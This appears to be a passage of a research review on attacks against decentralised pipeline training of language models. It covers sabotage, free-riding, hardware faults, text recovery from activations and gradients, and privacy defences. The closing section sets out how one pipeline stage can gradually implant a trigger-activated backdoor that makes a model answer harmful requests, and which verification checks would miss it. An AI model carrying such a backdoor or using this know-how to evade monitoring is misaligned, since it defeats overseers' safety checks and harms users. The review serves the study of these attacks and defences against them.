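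The team fine-tuned existing models, meaning they continued training them on new text. They measured the result by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The table gives their results for two older public models, OPT (350 million parameters) and GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters).

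| Model and text | No attack | Forward, 0.3 | Forward, 0.7 | Backward, 0.3 | Backward, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, Wikipedia articles | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT, abstracts of papers | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2, abstracts of papers | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
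| GPT-2, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At the higher rate, perplexity rose in all 12 attacked runs, and at least tenfold in ten of them. The largest increase in Lu and colleagues' results is about 87-fold, although they write that perplexity rose more than 200-fold. In a separate test on a larger model, the seven-billion-parameter Bloom, a forward attack raised perplexity on paper abstracts from 59 to 818.

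At the lower rate, the attacked model oddly did better than the clean one in seven of the 12 runs. Lu and colleagues suggest that honest messages outweighed the bad ones, and that the clean model had overfitted, learning its training text too closely and doing worse on other text. This is plausible, since developers often deliberately disturb training slightly to prevent overfitting. The team's defended models, which skip suspect stages when an attack occurs, also beat the clean models. A smaller Bloom model reached a perplexity of 22.5 with the defence and 67.2 in clean training.

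If the clean models had overfitted, they are a poor baseline, and we can learn little from the results at 0.3 about how much tampering a pipeline can tolerate. The increases at 0.7 are far too large for overfitting to explain. There was also only one pipeline, so no honest replicas diluted the attacks.

### Which attacks hurt in which direction

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on 128 workers, in a pipeline of 16 single-layer stages with eight replicas of each stage. The first stage and the last two were honest, and a quarter of the workers in each of the remaining 13 stages were malicious. After 1,000 clean steps, the attackers began to cheat in groups of six, and training ended at step 5,000. The first six made up less than 5 per cent of the workers, but six attackers placed at random would on average reach 55 per cent of the eight pipelines.

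The final loss on held-out text was 3.82 without an attack or a defence. The table shows the loss with an attack and no defence.

| What the attackers send | As activations | As activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Ones | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Random numbers with standard deviation 1 | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| The true message with every sign flipped | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| The true message with 1 per cent of signs flipped | 4.67 | 3.98 |
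| Their own message from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| The true message with noise added | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| Noise with the true message's mean and spread | 7.68 | 4.18 |

The loss of 11.76 with zeroed activations matches that of a model that assigns equal probability to every token. The model used Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the natural logarithm of 128,256 is 11.76. The layers in this design add no constants, so an input of zeros stays zero to the end and gives every token the same score. The match is so close that the attackers were probably still sending zeros while the team measured the loss. If so, the figure reflects those zeros as well as any damage to the weights.

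A backward attack cannot distort the test in this way, because measuring the loss needs only a forward pass. The loss of 10.63 after attackers sent ones as activation gradients therefore comes from damaged weights. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, activation gradients are orders of magnitude smaller than activations, so a gradient made of ones is far larger than normal. When the replicas of an earlier stage average their weight gradients, the corrupted gradient outweighs the rest. The team also used gradient clipping, which shortens any update that is too long but does not change the direction the attacker gave it.

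The size of a corrupted message therefore matters most on the backward pass. Flipped signs, zeros and noise of the usual size all did limited damage there, because the honest replicas could outweigh them. The exception was the message from 100 steps earlier, which raised the loss to 10.16 despite its normal size. The paper does not explain why, but one possibility is that old gradients consistently push the weights in an outdated direction, whereas random noise tends to cancel out.

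On the forward pass, an attack does more damage when it destroys the content of the message. Adding noise to a true activation left most of the information about the text intact, and the loss rose only to 3.89. Replacing the activation with noise of the same mean and spread removed that information, and the loss rose to 7.68. On the backward pass, adding noise did more damage than replacing the message.

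Dolatabadi and colleagues say forward attacks can do more harm because activations are larger, which leaves more room to change them, and because a false activation affects more stages. The second reason helps explain why sending zeros forward had a different effect from sending them backward. But the backward attack did more harm in four of the table's eight rows, so neither direction is always more dangerous.

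The results also show that the size of a disturbance is a poor predictor of its harm on the forward pass. Flipping every sign shifts an activation by twice its length, replacing it with zeros shifts it by its length, and flipping 1 per cent of the signs shifts it by about a fifth of its length. The full flip, the largest of these changes, did the least damage. Later layers may have learned to cope with it because it is the same change every time.

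Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences, such as 3.89 against 3.94, may not mean much. The pattern was almost identical on two other text datasets. Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran SWARM on 128 rented servers with a mixture of attacks, and unprotected training broke down there too. Because SWARM's routes change, a bad worker can reach more workers over time than in the main experiment's fixed grid, where its neighbours never change.

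### Workers who only want to save effort

A free-rider wants the benefits of taking part without doing the work. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the idea to this field. It describes a participant with no data who makes up a plausible update to collect a reward or receive the finished model.

The simplest way to free-ride is to return the model unchanged. If one of ten equally weighted workers does this, the mean update is $0.9\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the honest workers' mean update, so training moves in the right direction but more slowly. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proves that such training still converges, on average, to the model that the honest participants would have produced alone. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the shape of the loss and the randomness of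 training. The random variation in the result grows with the share of the data that free-riders claim to have. Free-riders can also add a little noise to make their updates look like real training, without changing the average result. They usually want the finished model to be good, so they have a reason to avoid damaging it.

In a pipeline, a worker who sends zeros to avoid the forward computation does the same damage as a saboteur, even without meaning harm, because the next stage receives no information about the text. In the three-weight model, the third weight gets no gradient and the other two are pushed in the wrong direction. Sending zeros also produced the worst result in the experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues.

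A worker who does the forward pass honestly but returns zeros on the backward pass is much closer to a federated free-rider. The earlier stages learn nothing from that microbatch, but their other replicas still supply good gradients, and the loss was 3.94 instead of 3.82. This is also the more tempting shortcut, because the backward pass normally takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Snewin describes a worker who instead returns random gradients, which take little computation to generate. Random activation gradients raised the loss to 9.60 in the same experiment, so a worker who tries to hide the skipped work this way may do much more harm than one who returns zeros.

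In a pipeline, the closest equivalent of returning the model unchanged is returning the activation unchanged. Each transformer block adds its result to its input, so a worker who passes the input on unchanged in effect skips its layers. Neither research team tested this as an attack. It would probably do much less harm than returning zeros, since the defence of Lu and colleagues deliberately bypasses two stages when it detects tampering, and their models still trained well.

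Pipeline workers also have less reason to care about the result, because none of them receives the whole model. Paying them can give them a reason. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a pipeline that pays participants through a blockchain in proportion to their contribution, estimated from the effect of removing or replacing individual workers. Pluralis' open run in 2025 had less protection. Snewin writes that it used only a weak check that participants were running the intended code.

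### Faulty hardware

Even without an attacker, a defective processor can send corrupted messages. Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware computes a wrong result and reports no error. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes how the rest of the system accepts the wrong value as valid, so it can pass through activations and gradients into the weights while the loss still looks normal.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared healthy machines with defective ones that a cloud company had taken out of service. Most of the errors were small, but some models still ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines, and some runs showed sudden jumps in the loss. These effects are milder than those of the deliberate attacks, as one would expect from accidental errors.

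In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied intermittent faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced a "not a number" value, which a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result. Any arithmetic on this value gives "not a number" again, so it can spread through the later layers and back into the gradients. They found that repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update largely repaired the damage, because an intermittent fault will probably not recur straight away. Repetition may not work against a dishonest worker, who can send the same false message again.

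## What a stage can learn about the training data

In federated averaging, only the server sees the individual updates, so an honest-but-curious worker has little to study. Even the server has to infer the text from the updates. In a pipeline, any contributor with a middle stage can try to read other people's text from the activations, which represent each token separately. A contributor who did a sixteenth of the work in one of Agora's middle stages throughout the run would have received activations for about 31 billion tokens.

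### Reconstructing text from a model update

Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from their gradients. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) traces it to DLG, an attack that Zhu and colleagues published in 2019. The attacker has the model and the gradient that a victim sent, and looks for an example that would have produced the same gradient:

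1. Fill a dummy example $x'$ and its correct answer $y'$ with random numbers.
2. Run the model on them and compute the gradient.
3. Measure its distance from the victim's gradient, $\lVert \nabla_\theta L(x', y') - \nabla_\theta L(x, y) \rVert^2$.
4. Adjust $x'$ and $y'$ to shrink the distance, and repeat.

A simple case shows why a gradient contains so much information about its input. If a layer multiplies the input $h_t$ of token $t$ by a matrix $W$, and $\delta_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the result, the weight gradient is

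$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t\, h_t^\top .$$

Suppose there is one token with $h = (2, -1, 3)$ and $\delta = (0.1, 0.4)$. The rows of the gradient are $(0.2, -0.1, 0.3)$ and $(0.8, -0.4, 1.2)$. Both are multiples of the input, so the attacker can read the input, except for its scale, from either row.

With several tokens, each row is a mixture of their inputs. If there are fewer tokens than numbers in each input, these mixtures span only part of the input space, and the attacker can test which vocabulary entries lie in that part. DAGER, a 2024 attack, exploits this in the attention layers of a language model. The test becomes less selective as the number of tokens grows. At a width of 4,096, a single sequence of 4,096 tokens can span the whole space, and every vocabulary entry then passes the test.

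Other attacks use knowledge of language. FILM (2022) recovers the set of words in a batch and then uses a language model to arrange them into sentences. *SOMP* (2026) treats an update as the sum of gradients from several texts and looks for the few candidate texts that best explain the sum. It reconstructs text better than earlier attacks, with the largest gains on long sequences and larger batches. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers have underestimated the threat because earlier attacks did not suit practical training, where some gradients may be missing or altered.

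Keeping text on participants' own machines therefore does not guarantee privacy. The main protection is that an update mixes many tokens together, and better attacks are weakening that protection. These attacks also require the server's access to individual updates.

### What a stage has instead

Pipeline activations keep each text separate. Seventeen bits are enough to identify a token in Llama 3's vocabulary, but an activation of width 4,096 has 4,096 numbers for each token. Those numbers also depend on earlier tokens, but the original token remains easy to identify because each transformer block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

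However, gradient inversion requires running a dummy example through the model and comparing the results. A stage cannot do this because it has neither the complete model nor the complete gradient. Two experiments suggest that this limits what a stage can recover, although they used different models and measures. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) applied an extended version of DLG to the activation gradients at one boundary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model, and recovered less than 2 per cent of the tokens.

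In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker all the model's current weights. With those weights, two later gradient attacks, TAG and LAMP, reached ROUGE-1 scores of 0.53 to 1.00. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a reconstruction shares with the original, and a score of 1 means they all match.

### The activation inversion attack

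*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) shows how an attacker can work around not having the other stages' layers. Developers often fine-tune a public model on private text, which barely changes the early layers. When Dai and colleagues compared the activations of the same text before and after fine-tuning, the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrays point in the same direction, was close to 1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the later ones. An attacker can therefore use a public copy of the base model to estimate which activations a given text produces.

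The attack has three steps:

1. Run public text through the early layers of the public model, and record each text with its activations.
2. Train an attack model on these pairs to produce the text from the activations.
3. Give the attack model the activations that arrive during the real run.

Dai and colleagues tested three models, each split into six stages with a curious worker at the third. They trained the attack models on Wikipedia articles and attacked training runs on web pages, scientific papers, a mixed collection called the Pile, and invented personal records. They deliberately overfitted the victim models, which moved those models further from their public versions and made the attack harder.

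| Victim model | ROUGE-1 across the four datasets | Exact email addresses | Exact phone numbers | Exact birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.84 to 0.98 | 55% | 25% | 100% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 0.80 to 0.97 | 62% | 42% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 to 0.96 | 42% | 16% | 95% |

An exact match required every letter and digit in the right order, ignoring spaces and punctuation. The paper's introduction attributes the 62 per cent to GPT2-XL, but the results show that the figure is for Bloom. Long random strings were harder to recover. Depending on the model, the attack recovered between 4 and 17 per cent of the 32-digit identification codes, though many of the failed attempts had only a few wrong characters.

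The personal records were randomly generated, so the attack model could not have learned them beforehand. Dai and colleagues also tried to extract the same details by prompting the finished models. The better of two methods recovered at most 18 per cent of the email addresses and 1 per cent of the phone numbers. In these tests, a worker who observed the training learned far more than someone who could only prompt the finished model.

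The attack works less well at later stages, where fine-tuning changes the activations more, but it still recovered some of the content there. It also needs an attack model with the same architecture as the victim. Against Bloom on the personal records, a small attack model built like Bloom had a perplexity of 17, while those built like Mistral and Qwen had perplexities above 7,000. This requirement does little to stop a contributor, who has to know the architecture to run a stage.

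The attack also needs a public base model, which is a more serious limit. All the experiments used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, in which the early layers start from random weights. An attacker in a pretraining run has no public model to imitate unless the organiser publishes checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The attacker could still train an attack model if they learned which texts had produced some of the activations. Dai and colleagues did not test this, so their recovery rates do not apply to a run like Agora's.

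### What the returned gradients add

The activation gradients that a stage receives also contain clues about the text. Suppose the model's last layer scores each vocabulary entry $v$ by multiplying the activation $h_t$ by a vector $e_v$, and gives that entry probability $p_v$. If the correct next token is $y$, the loss at that position has the gradient

$$-\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t} = e_y - \sum_v p_v\, e_v .$$

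The negative of the activation gradient points towards the correct next token's vector and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. This signal is less distinct in earlier layers but still present.

In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) measured how much activation gradients help an attacker recover text. They split GPT-2 after the sixth of its 12 layers. Their attacker had only the public weights of the first six layers and 32 short public passages. The attacker used a linear formula to turn each activation into 32 likely tokens, then ran these candidates through the public layers and kept those whose activations best matched the real ones. A second attacker took half the candidates from the activation gradients instead.

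| What the attacker saw | Tokens recovered | 32-token passages recovered without error |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 94.20% | 13.71% |
| Activations and activation gradients | 97.38% | 37.77% |

The two measures differ so much because a single wrong token makes the whole passage count as wrong. If errors were independent, 94.2 per cent accuracy per token would mean getting all 32 tokens right in $0.942^{32}$, or about 15 per cent, of passages. The stricter measure also exaggerates what the attacker missed. The first token was wrong in nearly half of the reconstructions, but in about a third of those cases the only error was an extra space.

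Using only the gradients, an attacker recovered 24 per cent of tokens when the model was split after layer three and 50 per cent when it was split after layer six. The activations were slightly harder to read after layer six than after layer three. For an attacker at a later stage, more revealing gradients may therefore partly make up for less readable activations.

Recovery also depends on the text. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, an even simpler attack recovered 63 per cent of tokens from Wikipedia, 65 per cent from computer code and all of them from artificial clinical notes. The notes followed a template, so this result doesn't show that real medical records would be as easy to recover.

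These experiments used small models and short passages, but Jin and colleagues found similar leaks in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their strongest attack, BiSR, combines activations with gradients. When no defence was used, it reached ROUGE-1 scores of 0.95 to 1.00 on banking requests, general service requests and mental-health conversations. The attacker knew the current weights of every layer, which a pipeline contributor normally would not.

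### Making earlier layers leak

A dishonest worker can also change the early layers to make their activations easier to read. The attack comes from split learning, a relative of pipeline training in which a data owner runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed that the server can use the gradients it returns to choose what the owner's layers learn.

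The server first trains two small networks on public data like the owner's. One turns each example into an activation, and the other turns the activation back into the example. A third network learns to distinguish the first network's activations from the owner's. The server then sends the owner gradients that push the owner's layers toward activations the third network cannot distinguish from the first network's. After enough steps, the owner's layers produce the kind of activations that the second network has learned to decode.

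Pasquini and colleagues accurately reconstructed simple images after about 1,000 steps and faces after about 3,000. Giving the owner more layers slowed the attack but hardly reduced its final accuracy. The attacker did not need to know the owner's weights or architecture. The attack also works from any later position in a chain, because the stages between the attacker and the owner pass the false gradients back.

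In principle, this removes the main limit of activation inversion, since the attacker needs no public base model. Nobody seems to have shown that it works on language models. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) marks the methods designed for language models or tested on them, which include BiSR but none of the attacks that steer the owner's layers. *LLM-Attack Suite* includes code for active servers but no successful test of it against a real language model.

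The attack is also easier to notice than passive reading, because it replaces the real training task. A data owner can occasionally send examples with random labels and check whether the returned gradients react as they should. According to the survey, a later attack called SplitSpy evades this check by spotting the test examples and returning honest gradients for them. In a pipeline, an attacker who controls one of a stage's 16 replicas would also have to outweigh the other 15, and gradients large enough to do that could be noticed.

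Federated averaging is also open to an active attack, in which a malicious server alters the weights it sends out so that the returned updates reveal more about the training data. That attacker has to control how the model is distributed, whereas any pipeline worker who returns gradients can try to steer the layers before it.

### Why adding messages together does not work

Secure aggregation protects a federated update by letting the server learn only the sum of all the updates. Suppose three machines want to report 3, 5 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one machine adds to its report and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 20 for the first and second machines, 50 for the first and third, and 10 for the second and third, the machines send

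$$3+20+50=73, \qquad 5-20+10=-5, \qquad 7-50-10=-53 .$$

The secrets cancel in the sum, which is 15, so the server can compute the average without seeing any single update. An attacker using a method such as *SOMP* may still recover something from the sum, but has to separate texts from different people and cannot easily tell whose text is whose. However, secure aggregation also weakens security, because a server that sees only the sum cannot take a median or discard a suspicious update.

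The method suits federated averaging because the server needs only the average. The next stage of a pipeline needs the individual activations, so it could not use their sum or median. Pasquini and colleagues also note that activations in split learning cannot be aggregated. The survey describes a system that does average them, at an intermediate machine, and concludes that this inevitably harms the model.

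Adding a secret number to a single activation does not solve the problem either, because layers apply non-linear functions. The data owner could remove the secret's effect after a matrix multiplication, since $W(h + r) = Wh + Wr$, but a non-linear function can make this impossible. If the function replaces negative numbers with zero, an activation of 4 with a secret of −10 becomes −6 and then 0, and nobody can recover the 4.

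Secure aggregation can still hide the weight gradients that replicas of one stage combine, but those replicas have already received the activations.

### Noise and disguises

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each activation before sending it. Jin and colleagues compared this with three other defences while fine-tuning language models. The data owner ran the first and last layers, and a server trying to learn the owner's data ran the middle ones. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on sorting banking requests into 77 types. Without fine-tuning, the model classified 54.3 per cent of requests correctly.

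| Defence | Accuracy after fine-tuning | ROUGE-1 of the stolen text (BiSR) | Extra training time* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 0.97 | None |
| Noise added to the token vectors | 62.4% | 0.96 | 14% |
| Noise added to the activations | 52.5% | 0.97 | About zero |
| NoPeek, which trains activations to depend less on the input | 0.0% | 0.97 | 7% |
| PrivPair, a learned disguise | 66.4% | 0.08 | 38% |

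*Measured on mental-health conversations.

Noise added to the activations cancelled the whole benefit of fine-tuning but still left the text readable. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the way language models learn. The model is trained to predict the input text shifted by one token, so an attacker who can make the same predictions has the text. Training teaches the model to make them despite the noise, and an attacker with a copy of the model can do the same.

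Stronger noise hides more of the training data. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, a large amount of noise lowered token recovery from 77–90 per cent to 10–55 per cent, depending on the text. The later layers have to learn from the same noisy activations, so the noise probably also harms training.

Jin and colleagues designed PrivPair, which uses two small networks that the data owner keeps secret. One disguises the activation before it leaves, and the other repairs what comes back. Across four models and three datasets, the BiSR attack never scored above 0.27 against it. Most of the extra time went into preparing the two networks, so the percentage overhead would be lower in a longer run.

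The low scores come from a decoder trained on ordinary activations. Jin and colleagues did not retrain it on disguised ones because the attacker lacks the secret network. An attacker who knew the text behind some disguised activations might do better.

PrivPair also requires the server's layers to stay fixed, because layers that learned from disguised activations would not work properly without the disguise. This suits a data owner who wants to borrow computing power for fine-tuning, but not a pipeline such as Agora, whose purpose is to train the contributors' layers.

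Another disguise mixes each activation with one from earlier text. Politis and Pappas found that this reduced the share of passages recovered without error to 1.5 per cent or less, but the attacker still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of the tokens. The mixing also raised the model's perplexity by 27 to 32 per cent.

Compression offers little privacy. *LLM-Attack Suite* compressed each activation from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256, and an attacker who knew the compression method still recovered between 19 and 69 per cent of tokens on average, depending on the layer.

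A defence can also protect one kind of message and leave another exposed. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, audited a system that combined decoys, compression, noise and secret rotations of the activations. Each batch contained 32 real rows of numbers and 48 decoy rows. An attack on the activations recovered only about one more token in a hundred than always guessing the most common token.

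The data owner computed the loss and sent activation gradients back to the untrusted machine. The decoys did not affect the loss, so their gradients were exactly zero. Anyone who looked for the zeros could identify every real row in all 4,096 batches of each run. This made the decoys useless, though it did not reveal the text. Limiting the size of the gradients and adding noise prevented this identification and raised the loss by only about 0.01.

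The untrusted machine trained only a stand-in with about 100 parameters instead of the model's real middle layers. The protection's low penalty is therefore weak evidence of what the penalty would be when strangers train billions of parameters. Politis and Pappas also left several attacks untested, including those that combine observations from many training steps.

### Encryption, trusted hardware and local layers

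Ordinary encryption protects messages from outsiders on the network, but the next stage has to decrypt an activation before using it. With homomorphic encryption, a stage could compute on an encrypted activation without reading it and return a result that only the data owner could decrypt. According to the survey, the extra computation and communication are prohibitive for fine-tuning split language models. Lu and colleagues also expect encryption to slow pipeline training greatly, though they did not measure the slowdown.

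Trusted hardware would let a stage work at closer to normal speed. The processor decrypts the activation inside a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and it proves to the sender which program is running there. The sender has to trust the manufacturer and hope that an owner with physical access cannot break the protection. Requiring trusted hardware would also limit who could join, since consumer graphics cards generally lack it. The comparisons by Jin and colleagues and by Politis and Pappas cover only software defences, so they don't measure the overhead of this option.

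Data owners can also keep the early layers on their own machines so that contributors don't receive the raw text, but this alone gave little protection in the experiments with GPT-2. Moving the split from layer three to layer six lowered token recovery only from 97.4 to 94.2 per cent, even though the owner then ran half the model. In Jin and colleagues' setup, the data owner kept the last layers as well, and BiSR still recovered nearly everything.

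Running more layers locally gives the owner more of the work and contributors less, which defeats the purpose of the pipeline. For a model with three billion parameters, the owner in Jin and colleagues' paper needed about 2.7 GB of memory for its local layers, on a small computer with 8 GB. In Agora, Pluralis ran 12 of the 32 transformer blocks itself.

### When the text is already public

What a stage can learn matters much less if the training text comes from the public web. Three of Dai and colleagues' four datasets were public collections, so an attacker who reconstructed them would have gained text that anyone could download. Those results show that the method works, but not that it caused any harm. Only the fourth dataset, which contained invented personal records, represented data worth stealing.

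When the training text is public, federated averaging also loses its privacy advantage, and an organiser has little reason to accept lower accuracy or longer training to keep the text secret. A leak would do little harm to the contributors to a pipeline like Agora, because the text is not theirs.

Even when every training document is public, a contributor who could read the activations would learn which documents the organiser had selected and in what proportions, which developers often treat as trade secrets. The training data may also include licensed or private material. An attacker who knew the public part could match its documents to their activations and use the pairs to train a decoder for the rest. This attack on pretraining is plausible, but none of these experiments tried it.

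The risk also rises if someone later fine-tunes the model on private text with the same kind of pipeline. If the organiser has published the pretrained weights by then, a curious stage operator has the public base model that activation inversion needs.

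## How one stage can plant a hidden behaviour

Sabotage is usually visible in the loss, but a backdoor attacker needs the model to train normally and pass its tests, or nobody will use it. Organisers measure the loss on ordinary text without the attacker's trigger, so a backdoored model can have the same loss as a clean one. The defence by Dolatabadi and colleagues targets attacks that disrupt training, and they list backdoors among the threats it does not address.

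### How a federated participant does it

A federated participant has a full copy of the model and its own data, so it can train a backdoor and test the trigger before sending anything. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used this access to make an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and to make a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose.

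Averaging gets in the attacker's way. If ten participants count equally and the attacker wants to move the model by $D$, an ordinary update moves it by only $D/10$, and later honest updates wear that away. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore scaled the update up. With ten participants, the attacker sends $10D$, and the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\Big(10D + \sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_k\Big) \approx w_t + D .$$

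The approximation works best late in training, when the honest updates $\Delta_k$ largely cancel out. In the image experiments, a single scaled update made the backdoor work almost every time, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The backdoor faded over later rounds, probably faster when the trigger resembled honest participants' data. In word prediction with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers using this method did as well as 400 who only trained on poisoned examples.

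Limiting the length of updates would make this method less effective, and *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers the method less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over several rounds.

Attackers who control enough participants hardly need to enlarge their updates. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models of about seven billion parameters with up to four malicious participants out of ten, who enlarged their updates by only a fifth. In one test, the trigger was meant to make a Llama model write negative opinions. Under plain averaging, the model did so in 44 to 92 per cent of cases with the trigger, depending on the attack, and in at most 3 per cent without it. In another test, the trigger was meant to make the same model answer harmful requests, but the model answered them about as often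 without the trigger, so those attacks weakened its safety in general instead of planting a hidden behaviour.

Chen and colleagues' defence looks for updates that are too similar, because attackers with a shared goal send more similar updates than honest participants with different data. It stopped the negative opinions completely, though a few attacks in other tests still succeeded 15 to 21 per cent of the time. It would presumably work less well against a lone attacker, because there would be no other malicious updates to match.

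Averaging also does little to counter a weak bias that many participants' updates share. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) considers honest participants who each unknowingly train on a few poisoned examples. Their updates all shift the model slightly towards the backdoor, and these shifts add up.

### What a middle stage has to work with

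A contributor in the middle of a pipeline can't choose the training text or the correct answers, and without the other layers it can't run the model to test a trigger. But it alone controls its own weights. If its stage has no replicas, those weights aren't averaged with anyone else's, so any change it makes enters the finished model at full strength.

Work on split learning first suggested that the attacker's lack of information protected the model. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023), the attacker ran the later layers and even had the correct labels. The attacks used altered gradients to try to teach the data owner's layers the trigger. Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Dullahan* that these attacks performed poorly.

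Pu and colleagues then succeeded with less information. Their attacker ran only the middle layers of an image classifier and saw neither the training images nor the labels. It recorded the activations it received and used similar public images to build a stand-in for the owner's early layers. It used the stand-in to estimate how a trigger, a small white square in an image, would change the activations. The attacker sent no false messages during training. After training had finished, it adjusted its own layers to turn that change into the output typical of a chosen class. Across three classifiers and three sets of images, the trigger worked in 75 to 100 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points.

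### A backdoor in a language model

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a language model from a single pipeline stage. They describe it as the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism, but Pu and colleagues had already done something similar with image classifiers. The main advances are therefore attacking a language model and inserting the backdoor during training.

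Ersoy and colleagues tested an attack on someone who fine-tunes a public chat model on other people's machines. They divided a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters into four stages of four layers each and trained it on conversations about finance. The attacker ran the second stage and wanted the model to behave normally unless a prompt contained a trigger word, in which case it would give detailed answers to harmful requests that it should refuse.

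Before the run, the attacker takes the public base model and trains only the layers of its future stage, using public examples of safe and unsafe answers. It then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get a direction of weight change that produces the backdoor. During the run, the attacker's machine does its normal work but also gradually adds this change to its own weights.

To prepare the change, the attacker needs text, outputs and all the other layers, which the public model and public data supply. During the real run, the attacker needs access only to the stage's own weights. The prepared change still works there, presumably because fine-tuning leaves the other stages close to their public versions. Activation inversion relies on the same similarity.

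Ersoy and colleagues tested the finished model on harmful requests that the attacker had not trained on, and used a second model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. Adding the trigger lowered the share of safe answers from 80 to 6 per cent. Fine-tuning without the attack also left about 20 per cent of answers unsafe, so the backdoor does not account for all of the 94 per cent that were unsafe with the trigger. The loss on held-out finance text was almost the same with and without the attack.

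They then gave the model further safety training, which an organiser might do as a precaution. The backdoor still worked on more than 60 per cent of the harmful requests. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was only a tenth of that used for fine-tuning, so stronger safety training might remove more of the backdoor. An organiser who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly.

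Inserting the whole change at the start worked less well than adding it gradually. Safety training erased it, and Gensyn, the company where some of the team work, reports in *Backdoor in the Middle* that it caused an obvious spike in the loss. The paper doesn't explain why the gradual version lasted longer. Possibly the other stages adapt to a gradual change, whereas training partly undoes a sudden one.

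### False messages and altered weights

The saboteurs of the earlier experiments replaced the honest activation $h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\, \theta_s)$ with something else. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker instead sends

$$\tilde h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\; \theta_s + \delta_s),$$

where $\delta_s$ is the part of the prepared change added so far. The stage computes this message correctly from the weights it holds, and the activation gradients it returns are correct for those weights too. The fault lies in the machine's state and not in its transmission.

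An attacker can also plant a backdoor by sending false messages. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) describes split-learning attacks in which a participant manipulates the activations it sends so that the server's layers learn the trigger. These activations don't match what an honest computation would produce, so a checker could look for the mismatch.

The table shows which kinds of check should catch each fault. In the last column, only the first entry is based on an experiment with this attack. The others are inferences from how the checks work.

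| Check | False messages | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the loss | Catches serious sabotage | Misses a gradual change |
| Compare messages with earlier ones | Catches many attacks | Probably misses a gradual change |
| Repeat the computation with weights that the stage supplies | Catches them | Misses them |
| Repeat the computation with weights that the checker has kept up to date itself | Catches them | Catches them |
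| Repeat the stage's weight updates from a trusted starting point | Not designed for this | Catches them |

The third and fourth rows differ only in where the checker gets its weights. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Position*, has each stage check the previous one by keeping a copy of its layers and repeating its work. The copy and the original must "remain identical" throughout training. If the checker keeps them identical by downloading the attacker's current weights, both machines compute with the backdoor and their results agree. If the checker starts from the agreed weights and applies the honest updates itself, the results should differ after the attacker's first insertion.

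The second row is less certain. Dolatabadi and colleagues' verifier caught attackers whose messages drifted slowly towards a chosen target. But without verification that drift raised the loss to about 7.8, so it was far more disruptive than a change that barely affects performance on ordinary text. Gensyn warns that verification based on learning metrics may provide no security against its attack.

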